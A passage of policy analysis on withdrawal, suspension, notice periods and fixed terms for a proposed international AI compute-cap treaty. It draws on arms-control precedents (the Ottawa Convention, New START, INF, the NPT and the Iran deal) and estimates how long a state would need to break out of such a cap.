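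Ukraine moved quickly to suspend the Ottawa Convention. According to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*, parliament passed the law and the president signed it on 15 July, the law came into force on 17 July, and Ukraine informed the UN on 18 July. The notice, published in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long and dates the suspension from 17 July. The UN's message passing it on to the other members is dated 21 July, four days after the suspension had supposedly begun.

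Ukraine's notice cites the Vienna Convention only in general terms, but the draft law behind it invoked Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that it had joined the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine, and that it could not have foreseen a Russian invasion.

Human Rights Watch (2025) disputes this on several grounds. The mine ban applies "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. Ukraine may not have expected this war, but it could have expected some war, and it accepted a treaty written for wars. Human Rights Watch also reads Article 73 of the Vienna Convention as excluding Article 62 once states are fighting each other. That last point seems overstated, because Article 73 leaves the effect of hostilities on treaties outside the convention's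 rules and does not decide the question against Ukraine.

Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, takes the change-of-circumstances argument more seriously in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He reads the test as whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have. Ukraine may have consented on the unspoken condition that it would not have to fight a mine-laying neighbour without mines of its own. But no international tribunal has accepted a change-of-circumstances plea since the Vienna Convention came into force.

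Kolb also considers whether a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend, on the principle that whoever may do more may do less. This would be of limited help to Ukraine, because if the right to suspend comes from the withdrawal clause, it carries the same conditions, and the suspension would begin only when the war ended.

Ukraine's procedure is also open to objection. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires a state to notify the other parties of its claim and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object, but Ukraine gave them no such period. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that objected formally, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At their December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the treaty's members concluded that it "does not allow the suspension of its operation",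 but they attached no penalty to that finding.

Russia had suspended New START in a similar way. President Putin announced the decision on 21 February 2023, and it became Russian law within about a week. The treaty gave Russia the right to withdraw but not to suspend. Johnson notes that Russia relied partly on Article 62 and that the United States considered the suspension illegal.

Article 62 is hard to satisfy. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to escape a treaty on a system of dams. According to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (Taheran 2023), the court found that advances in environmental law were not "completely unforeseen" and had not radically transformed Hungary's obligations. Relations between Russia and the United States had collapsed by 2023, but their duties to admit inspectors and exchange data had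 not changed since 2010.

Russia said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, and the United States retaliated by withholding information of its own. From then until the treaty expired in February 2026, neither side could use inspections or data exchanges to check whether the other was keeping to the limits.

Under a compute cap, a suspension of this kind might be more dangerous than an open withdrawal. If a government suspended inspections but promised to respect the cap, it would not have said it was leaving, so the notice period would not start. The other members could no longer tell whether it had begun a forbidden run, and they would have to choose between trusting it and starting runs of their own.

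The American suspension of the INF Treaty had a firmer legal basis in principle. Article 60 lets either party to a bilateral treaty suspend it if the other commits a material breach. But Russia denied the breach, and no court or inspection body ruled on it, so in practice the United States decided for itself. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if members could suspend it based on their own intelligence reports.

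### How quickly a government can give notice

States have usually warned publicly some time before giving formal notice. The defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the mine ban treaty in March 2025, about three months before the first notices. President Trump announced the withdrawal from the INF Treaty in October 2018 and gave notice the following February. In such cases the other parties had more warning than the treaty required, but a drafter cannot rely on that.

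In the United States, the president can act almost at once. Taheran describes how early presidents sought congressional approval to end treaties, while later ones came to act alone. The first Trump administration left at least twelve major international agreements, five of which the Senate had approved as treaties. Only one dispute over whether a president can end a treaty alone has reached the Supreme Court. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Court dismissed the case without settling who has that power.

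International law requires only that someone entitled to speak for the state sign the notice, which for the United States normally means the president or the secretary of state. In December 2019 Congress barred the use of funds to withdraw from NATO and required 120 days' warning before any notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. The administration claimed that such rules intruded on the president's exclusive authority, and in May 2020 it gave notice under Open Skies without the 120 days' warning.

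Taheran argues that Congress can restrict the president's power to withdraw from treaties and that the courts should enforce the restriction. The Senate might, for instance, attach a condition when it approves a treaty. Such a condition could slow an American exit from an AI agreement, but a lawsuit to enforce it might easily outlast the notice period. When 32 members of the House challenged the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, a federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002, six months after the treaty had ended.

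### Closing the gaps

Preparation for banned activities will be the hardest loophole to close. An AI treaty could explicitly ban particular preparatory steps, as the ABM Treaty did with development and testing. It could also bar a state that has given notice from adding chips to its large data centres or running trial versions of the forbidden model. Inspectors could check for added chips more easily than for trial runs.

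A standstill would, however, encourage governments to prepare before giving notice, as Japan did with its battleship designs and the United States did with the site in Alaska. The rules on preparation would therefore have to apply from the start of the treaty, and a notice would add only closer inspection. Drafters would need to decide whether the other members could start preparing too. Letting them prepare would keep them from falling behind, but several governments would then be ready to train forbidden models on the day the first one left.

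A flat ban on suspension would probably be unwise. If inspectors found that one member had already begun a forbidden run, the others would not wait out a six-month notice period, and requiring them to do so would invite more violations. A better rule might allow suspension only after the inspection body confirms a serious violation. If a member stopped admitting inspectors or reporting its chips for any other reason, the treaty could treat that as a notice of withdrawal, dated from the first refusal. A state could then no longer get the benefits of leaving without starting the notice period.

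The remaining gap is the paused notice, which North Korea relied on in 2003. Requiring every new notice to run for the full period would close this gap but could discourage talks. A government willing to negotiate might refuse to revoke its notice, because it would have to start the period again if the talks failed. The treaty could let it postpone its departure once, to a fixed later date, provided it stayed under the cap and kept admitting inspectors until then.

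## How much notice would an AI agreement need?

The notice an AI agreement needs depends mostly on breakout time, which is how long a state would take to build a prohibited model once it started. If a departing state ignored its notice period and started at once, the other members would have only that much warning. No state has ever broken out of an AI treaty, so breakout time has to be estimated by adding up the time needed to obtain or free up chips, house them and train the model. Better algorithms shorten the training.

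### Chips and buildings

Under a compute cap, the leading AI powers could keep using most of the chips they already have to run permitted AI services, and a government that withdrew from the agreement could switch those chips to training. AI companies already move chips between the two uses, so the switch would probably take a few weeks at most, though the public might lose some services in the meantime.

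A state with few chips would have to buy them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia training chip, cost about $500,000. Ten thousand would cost roughly $310 million at that price, which many governments could afford. Finding a seller would be harder, because the paper's draft treaty tracks new AI chips and controls their export.

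The chips also need a building with enough power and cooling. Finke's figure of about four months for the fastest data centre so far comes from the research group Epoch AI, which also estimates twelve months for the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site. The shorter figure is probably the better guide to breakout, because 100,000 H100s drawing about 700 watts each would need 70 megawatts before cooling, a small fraction of a gigawatt.

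### Training

Recent models took less computation to train than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ FLOP. The pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest Claude models could still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, since Kaplan said only "most", and uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a working guess for one of them, Fable 5.0.

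The table shows how long such runs would take if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for an outsider's chips.

| Size of run | On 10,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9½ months | 29 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years 5 months | 87 days |

These are running times only. A failed run or a long period of testing would add to them.

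Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A treaty cap that low would cover more models, but a departing state could exceed it within days.

A state could exceed the cap without building anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a state's first forbidden run might produce nothing better than existing models. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would take. The estimates here therefore cover the time to a model like today's best, and nobody can say how much longer superintelligence would take.

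### Better algorithms

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms rather than computation. Nesov guesses that improvements made during 2026 let a developer reach the same result with about a third of the computation. If so, a state with 100,000 chips could match Fable 5.0 in 29 days instead of 87.

Progress also seems to be speeding up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. AI itself may explain some of the more recent acceleration. The evaluation group METR studied this possibility inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

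Tadepalli (2026) reports in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR credits AI with 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after counting the extra chips that the company probably gave its researchers for experiments. This reading is more hopeful for a treaty, because it means members could slow the decline in breakout time by limiting the chips available for research as well as the size of the largest runs.

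Some algorithmic improvements would matter more after a state left. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new techniques help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an invented example, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger run four times as efficient. Researchers working lawfully under a cap could collect such techniques for years, and their government would get the full benefit only after leaving. Estimates based on capped models would then overstate breakout time. But engineers who had trained nothing large for years might need several attempts at a large run.

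Putting the steps together gives rough totals for a state with 100,000 chips and a run of between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Starting point | Preparation | Training | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already in working data centres | Up to 1 month | 1–3 months | 1–4 months |
| Chips in hand, data centre built at record speed | 4 months | 1–3 months | 5–7 months |
| Chips in hand, gigawatt site built at the fastest planned speed | 12 months | 1–3 months | 13–15 months |

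The United States and China would both start from the first row unless the treaty had made them give up chips.

### The Iran deal's one-year target

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran first chose a breakout time, meaning the time Iran would need to get enough enriched uranium for one bomb, and then set limits to produce it. Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was two or three months. The limits on its centrifuges and uranium stocks were meant to keep that time to at least a year for about ten years.

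An AI treaty could do the same by limiting chips. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to take a full year, a state could have no more than

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.6 million seconds) ≈ 7,900 chips

A limit of 7,900 chips is less than a tenth of the 100,000 in the example above, and the chips removed would include those running ordinary AI services. Iran gave up a far smaller part of its economy when it gave up centrifuges. If better algorithms then cut the computation needed by two-thirds, 7,900 chips could finish the work in four months, and the limit would have to fall to about 2,600 to bring the time back to a year.

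Iran's breakout time also shrank, but mainly because Iran stopped observing the deal's limits after the United States left in 2018. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that it had fallen from about twelve months to about twelve days. Inspectors could count most of the centrifuges and weigh the uranium that made this possible. Better training algorithms could shorten an AI treaty's breakout time even if every member kept to the limits, and they are much harder to see.

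### A model of shrinking warning time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how warning time changes as an agreement ages. Breakout in this model is secret: two countries have agreed to pause, one resumes without giving notice, and the other must find out and respond in time. The model is still relevant to exit clauses because a state that leaves openly would have to do the same catching up.

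In the model, one country is six months behind the other. This is close to other estimates of how far China is behind the United States. Finke cites about seven months, and Scher and colleagues estimate around six. During the pause, both countries stop making their AI models more capable but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays fixed.

If the follower cheats, it advances in two ways. It does its own research at a rate *a*, and it learns from what the leader has already done, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap *G* each month:

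follower's speed = *a* + δ*G*

Learning from the leader slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research runs at a constant rate, it draws level after

T = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) ÷ δ months

where *G* is the gap when it starts and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose copying supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first, which makes δ*G*/*a* about 3.9, and closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month. T is then 12 months. A leader with a six-month lead could stand still for a year before losing it.

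Gan took those twelve months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the rate of copying to match, rather than deriving the figure from data. The model's own result is how that time changes during the pause.

The time a follower needs to catch up with the leader falls during the pause because the countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The leader's best model does not improve during the pause, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use. It would need 12.0 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after one year, and 5.74 months if it started after two.

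A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up much faster. If it were also six months behind and relied only on its own research, catching up would take 4.4 months at the start and 1.2 months after two years. The notice needed in a treaty between the United States and China therefore depends heavily on whether China's computing power is closer to the main example or to this one.

Gan then asks whether monitoring could deter cheating at a price both countries would pay. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond, and 1.0 if they race. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, so the chance that they discover it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

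*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, and monitoring at rate *m* reduces that gain by 27*m*, so neither will accept a rate above 0.056. The monitoring needed stays within that limit only if the window is at least 6.89 months. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the window becomes too short earlier, at month 10.9.

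These dates are not forecasts, because the payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of these values. Doubling the monitoring cost rules out the agreement from the start, while halving it keeps cooperation going until at least month 31.8. The model also assumes that losing the lead is decisive, even though in the main example the leader would restart and still reach the most advanced stage first. The fall in catch-up time is a more reliable result, since it requires only that computing power keeps growing during the pause.

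That fall makes a notice period less useful. Suppose the follower gives notice one year into the pause, obeys the limits until it leaves, and then races while the leader stands still. With no notice period, it would catch up in 8.61 months. With a twelve-month notice period, it would leave at month 24 and catch up 5.74 months later, which is 17.74 months after giving notice. The notice period adds only about nine months of warning because the follower keeps adding chips while it waits. If the treaty stopped it from adding chips after giving notice, the notice period would add the full twelve months.

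Warning also helps only if the other members would act on it. Gan tries a version with much graver risks, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then prefer letting the follower go ahead to joining the race, until about six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous. A government in that position could use a notice period only if it had a response other than training its own model, such as sanctions or sabotage.

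### Four, six or twelve months

Three proposals for a compute cap suggest three different notice periods.

| Proposal | Notice period | Reason given | During the notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty, 2023 | 6 months | None | Cap still applies; no special rules |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 2025 | 12 months | To discourage exits and allow time to make the state's departure safe | State gives up or disables its large chip clusters |
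| Finke's recommendations, 2026 | 4 months | To let members stay ahead of an outsider | Cap still applies; no special rules |

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) combines six months' notice with the supreme-interests clause and a statement of events, as the ABM and INF treaties did. The draft requires members to report where their large concentrations of chips are, but it leaves the rules for independent inspection to later negotiations. If those negotiations failed, the other members would have to rely on the departing state's reports and their own intelligence services during the six months.

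Scher and colleagues chose a twelve-month notice period because they want leaving to be difficult. They fear that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others would follow. The departing state must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it goes, and the year gives inspectors time to make sure it can no longer train dangerous models. In this draft, what happens during the wait matters more than its length, because a state that left with no chips would start well below the first row of the breakout table.

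Finke is guarding against a non-member that has enough chips for a training run at the cap and has just begun building a data centre. If the non-member built at record speed, four months' notice would free members from the cap by the time the data centre was ready.

A four-month notice period would leave members no time to delay. If the outsider takes four months to build a data centre and three to train a model, it would match the members' permitted models seven months after starting construction. Members with working data centres could finish a larger model in the same seven months, but only if they gave notice on the day construction began. If they took two months to detect the site and decide what to do, the outsider would catch up two months before their new model was ready. With a twelve-month notice period, they would need fifteen months even if they gave notice at once.

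Finke's choice also depends on the size of the cap. The recommendation assumes a cap of roughly the compute that one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. About 1,000 chips could complete a run at 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in both draft treaties, in a month. An outsider could put those chips in an existing building, so even four months' notice would be too long. But if the outsider had to build a gigawatt site, and this took twelve months, the fastest planned construction time, the same reasoning would allow a year's notice.

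The gap between four months and twelve comes mainly from different assumptions about whether members can stop outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would fail within a couple of years, when the next closest developer caught up, so they would stop outsiders with sanctions first and sabotage or military force as a last resort. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent an outsider from adding computing power, so they have to be free to outrun it. A government can accept a long notice period if it trusts the coalition to stop outsiders. If it doubts this, it will want a short one, and will have to accept that its rivals inside the treaty can leave quickly too.

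### A worked example

Suppose a departing state needs four months to prepare (P = 4) and three months to train its model (U = 3), and the treaty requires N months' notice. When the model arrives depends on what the state does while it waits:

- If the treaty allows preparation during the notice period, the state prepares while it waits and trains once it has left. The model arrives max(N, P) + U months after the notice, where max(N, P) is the larger of the two.
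- If the treaty freezes preparation until the state has left, the model arrives after N + P + U months.
- If the state breaks the limits on the day it gives notice, the model arrives after P + U months, whatever the notice period.

| Notice period | Preparation allowed | Preparation frozen | State breaks the limits at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 7 months | 11 months | 7 months |
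| 6 months | 9 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 15 months | 19 months | 7 months |

If the treaty allows preparation, notice adds warning only when it is longer than the time needed to prepare. A notice period of three or four months adds none, because a state that obeys every rule gets its model after seven months, which is as soon as a state that cheats from the first day.

Freezing preparation adds more time. Three months' notice with a freeze gives the others ten months, one more than six months' notice without a freeze. The freeze adds nothing if the state has prepared before giving notice, as Japan did with its battleship designs. P is then zero, and the model arrives N + 3 months after the notice with or without a freeze. If that state broke the limits at once, it would have its model in three months.

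The last column is the same in every row, so a longer notice period does nothing about a state that cheats, and inspection is the only remedy. The inspectors would have to be in place already, because some forbidden runs would be over before a visit could be arranged. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a member must answer questions about suspicious activity within five days and admit inspectors within 24 hours of the treaty's Executive Council calling for an inspection. That is fast enough to interrupt a three-month run, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 chips takes three days. The Council must also agree by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by giving inspectors continuous access to the registered chips at first.

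How much notice is enough depends on how quickly other states can respond. Suppose the withdrawing state and a rival each need four months to prepare and three to train a model, and the rival takes two months after the first state's notice to decide what to do. If the rival must also give notice and wait out the full period, it will finish two months after the first state whether the period is three months or twelve, because a longer period delays both equally.

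The result changes if the first state's departure releases every state from the cap on the same day, as it would in a treaty between two states. With three or four months' notice, the rival still finishes two months behind. The two finish together if the notice is long enough for the rival to decide and prepare before the cap ends, which here takes six months.

A freeze that applied only to the departing state would go further. With six months' notice, the rival could be ready to train on the day the cap ended, while the departing state would still need four months to prepare. Knowing this, a government thinking of leaving might decide to stay. But if it left anyway, the treaty would have helped produce two forbidden models instead of one.

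### Testing a two-speed clause

The two-speed exit suggested earlier is meant to address both dangers. None of the three proposals contains such a clause, so the terms tested here are invented. A member must ordinarily give twelve months' notice, but only three months' if the treaty's inspection body confirms that an outsider is close to completing a training run at the cap.

Finke's outsider needs four months to build and three to train. The inspection body spends one month confirming what the outsider is doing. A member with working data centres then gives three months' notice and trains for three months, so its larger model is ready in month seven, just as the outsider finishes. With twelve months' notice, the model would be ready in month sixteen. The three-month clause works in this case, but each additional month of investigation would put the member a month behind.

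The inspection body therefore has to act at least seven months before the outsider finishes, to allow one month for the investigation, three for the short notice period and three for the member's own training. The six-month test used earlier to define "nearing" the cap would allow withdrawal a month too late. For a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, allowing seven months lowers the number of chips that counts as a threat from about 16,000 to about 14,000. If algorithms then became three times as efficient, the number would have to fall to about 4,500, so the treaty would need a way to revise it often.

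A more serious weakness of the clause is that once the short route is open, members can use it against one another. A modest programme in a third country could release the United States and China from the long notice period that each had relied on to restrain the other. Either could then have a new model six months after giving notice instead of fifteen. A member that wanted to leave might arrange this by letting chips reach a friendly country outside the treaty. The treaty could deny the short route to a member that had supplied the chips, but proving that it had supplied them might take longer than three months.

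Raising the cap might work better than letting members leave. Finke already expects the cap to rise in stages as AI becomes safer to develop, and a confirmed outside threat could be another reason to raise it. A member with working data centres could start a larger run as soon as the inspection body had confirmed the threat, and finish in month four rather than month seven. Inspectors would stay in place and members would still be under a common cap. The short exit would then be needed only if members could not agree on a higher cap in time.

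## Should an AI agreement expire on a set date or run indefinitely?

If an AI treaty has a fixed term, a government that dislikes the cap can wait for the treaty to expire, and the governments that want to keep the cap have to act to preserve it. If the treaty runs indefinitely, a government that wants to drop the cap has to give notice and, under most security treaties, claim that something extraordinary has happened.

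Whether the agreement has a fixed or unlimited term has limited effect on how long a government determined to leave stays bound, if members can withdraw early. Finke recommends a five-year term but would let a member leave sooner on four months' notice. Scher and colleagues recommend an unlimited term, with withdrawal allowed on twelve months' notice.

### The case for a trial period

Most international agreements have a finite duration, although one might expect governments to commit permanently to show that they are serious. In a random sample described in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020), just over half of the environmental agreements and over 80 per cent of the economic ones are finite.

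Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, uses a model to explain why states choose fixed durations for agreements. In the model, states learn how an agreement divides the gains between them only by living under it, and then they renegotiate. A state can accept terms that might turn out badly because it will not be bound by them for long. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested a related model on a random sample of agreements and found that states use fixed durations more when uncertainty is high and when they are averse to risk, and less when fixed durations are burdensome.

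*Design in Context* (2014), Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam's reanalysis of Koremenos's data, argues that these choices depend on the agreements states already have with one another as well as on uncertainty. The United States and China have few agreements on AI to build on. Scher and colleagues mention a 2024 agreement between them that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons, but the two countries have never agreed to limit AI training.

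The 1962 International Coffee Agreement shows how a fixed term can help negotiators reach a deal. It gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) argues that the dispute could not have been resolved without an end date. The exporters accepted the first quotas because they could renegotiate them later, and they did so in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The United States, which joined to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, would probably have refused to join an indefinite cartel.

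Koremenos also points out that a permanent treaty may last because it requires little of its members. The coffee agreements expired, but they required the United States to give up free trade in coffee for a time, arguably a deeper commitment than the one it made in the permanent UN convention against racial discrimination.

A compute cap would easily meet Koremenos's test for high uncertainty. An agreement meets the test if shocks could substantially change who gains from it, or if nobody knows how it will work in practice. A new training method could favour whichever country had more data or more chips, and no inspector has ever policed a cap on training.

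A fixed term may also make the treaty quicker to negotiate. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon argues that when states expect an agreement to matter for a long time, they have more reason to keep it but also more reason to hold out for better terms. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Some of that gap may exist because states choose permanent terms for harder subjects. Even so, a year of extra bargaining would do more harm in AI than in most fields, because companies would keep training larger models in the meantime.

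How long a state wants an agreement to last also depends on how it expects its power to change. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that are hard to leave, because it could have bargained for better ones later. If China expected to catch up in chips within five years, it would want a chance to renegotiate then, and the United States would want the original terms to last. But each government might expect to be the stronger one in five years, in which case a short agreement would suit both.

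The coffee comparison is weak because failed talks could do more lasting harm under an AI treaty. When coffee quotas lapse, prices swing and exporters lose money, but they can agree on new quotas the following year. If an AI cap lapses for a year, someone may train the model that the cap was meant to prevent.

### What parties do before the end date

If a treaty expires on a set date, a government can get out of it without giving notice, explaining itself or breaking a promise. Expiry may also avoid the damage to relations that Schmidt measured for departing states, since no state has withdrawn for the others to resent. Everyone knows the date years in advance, so the expiry surprises nobody, but this is also a drawback because everyone can prepare for it.

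Fearon models the enforcement of agreements as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but loses the other's cooperation afterwards. If both sides know which round is the last, cheating in that round carries no such penalty. Coffee exporters had a reason to comply until their agreement ended because they expected a successor agreement. Parties to an AI cap would have the same reason only while they expected it to be renewed.

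If AI developers doubt that a treaty will be renewed, Finke expects them to spend its last years preparing for larger training runs. The treaty could restrict these preparations, but that would make it harder to enforce. Companies and other interest groups could also time their lobbying around the end date.

*The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (Harstad 2016) models a related problem in climate treaties, where the relevant preparation is investment in clean energy. In the model, countries pollute and invest in green technology over time. Short-term limits on emissions leave every country worse off than it would be with no treaty, because countries invest less when they expect to negotiate again soon.

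The reason is that a country with plenty of clean energy can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it for deeper cuts next time. Suppose a wind farm costs 10 and would save its owner 14 in the cost of meeting emission limits. Under a long treaty the owner keeps the 14 and builds. If a new negotiation is coming and the others can extract half the saving, the owner keeps 7 and does not build. (The numbers are invented.)

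For AI the logic partly reverses, because an approaching end date would encourage investment that the other parties fear, whereas under a climate treaty it discourages investment that they want. Chips, power stations and data centres strengthen a government's position in the next negotiation, because it can do well if the talks fail. Suppose an idle data centre costs 10 and would be worth only 6 to its owner once the compute cap ended. Nobody would build it for that alone, but if having it also wins concessions worth 5 from a nervous rival, the total is 11 and the government builds. The rival makes the same calculation, so both spend 10, the concessions cancel out, and both can break out of the cap faster than before.

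Governments might still delay some useful AI investments for the reason Harstad describes. A government that had found cheap ways to prove its compliance could expect the others to demand more inspections of it in the next round, so it might put off that work. The effect on safety research is less clear. Such research would help a government live with the cap for longer, but it would also make training less dangerous after the cap ended, so an approaching end date could increase spending on it.

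Harstad's remedies apply to AI better than his prediction about investment does. One is to make a short agreement more demanding, especially near its end. For AI, that might mean a freeze on new chips in the last year. Another is to avoid expiry altogether. A Belfer Center policy brief on Harstad's work recommends commitments that stay in force indefinitely unless all signatories agree to change them. It notes that trade agreements seldom have end dates, yet governments often renegotiate them. Under that rule, a country keeps its protection if talks fail, so its rivals gain less from building up capacity beforehand. A withdrawal clause in an AI treaty would weaken that protection, because a government could always threaten to leave.

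### The NPT's twenty-five years

The NPT began with a fixed review date and became permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union, its main drafters, wanted unlimited duration from the start. Several countries that would be giving up nuclear weapons, including Italy, West Germany and Switzerland, objected. Italy's delegate warned against confining future generations in an "iron corset".

In October 1967 Italy proposed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty run for a set number of years, then renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice. Graham (1989), in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, explains that this would have let governments leave without claiming that their supreme interests were in danger, while the treaty continued without anyone having to renew it. A plain end date would have reopened all the original disputes and pressured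 countries to be ready to acquire nuclear weapons the day after the treaty expired.

As a compromise, Article X required a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. Graham, then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the conference could not simply end the treaty, and that it would continue if the conference reached no decision. Others talked as if the treaty would expire in 1995. India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, whose country had never joined, called for a replacement, and Nigeria warned that some states might have no incentive to support an extension. Graham thought some governments were using the date to press the nuclear powers to disarm.

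On 11 May 1995 the parties extended the NPT indefinitely without a vote. As part of the bargain, they agreed to stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles, including a target of completing a test ban treaty by 1996. They also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. These were political decisions passed alongside the extension. Graham had argued that the conference could not attach new conditions to the extension without amending the treaty.

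Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. The countries without nuclear weapons had agreed to a permanent treaty, so they could not threaten to withhold a later renewal. The last three review conferences have ended without an agreed document. A renewal date in an AI treaty would give similar leverage to members with few chips, who might ask for access to advanced models or a share of the profits. That leverage could help keep the leading powers to their promises, but it could also let an unrelated dispute put the cap at risk.

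### New START and the Iran deal

New START entered into force in February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it by up to five more. The first ten years ended sixteen days after a new American president took office. The Trump administration had wanted to attach conditions to an extension and had not reached a deal. President Biden and President Putin agreed to the full five years days before the treaty was due to expire. If Trump had won the 2020 election, the treaty might well have ended in February 2021.

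New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement, three years after Russia had suspended its participation. Neither government had to cite an extraordinary event, as it would have had to do to withdraw. The first START treaty had also lapsed without a replacement, in December 2009, even though both governments wanted one. For the fourteen months until New START took effect, neither country had a right to inspect the other's missiles. That gap did little harm because the nuclear balance changes slowly, but a state that already had its chips in place could train a frontier model several times over in the same period.

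The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had several end dates. Limits on the number of centrifuges enriching uranium were to last ten years, and limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep were to last fifteen. Inspectors were to monitor the manufacture of centrifuge parts for twenty years and the supply of uranium ore for twenty-five. Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date.

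The advantage of this order is that inspectors remain after the limits expire and can warn the other parties of a build-up. But critics judged the Iran deal by what it would allow once the limits expired. President Obama conceded in 2015 that by the thirteenth to fifteenth years Iran's breakout time might shrink almost to zero. President Trump cited the end dates among his reasons for leaving the deal in 2018, although the first of the main nuclear limits still had more than seven years to run. An end date can therefore weaken support for an agreement long before that date arrives. A five-year AI cap could lose support in its second year if opposition politicians in one country campaigned on what a rival country would be free to build in the sixth.

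### Finke's five years

Instead of a set date, Finke prefers a "relaxation condition", which raises the compute cap when the parties meet it. Enough increases would amount to ending the treaty. Finke rates seven options against four criteria, ranked in the order given here. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether the danger has really been dealt with, even when companies are trying to satisfy it only on paper. Sovereignty means governments keep a plausible way out if they change their minds. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the condition has been met, and precedent means similar conditions have worked before.

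| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
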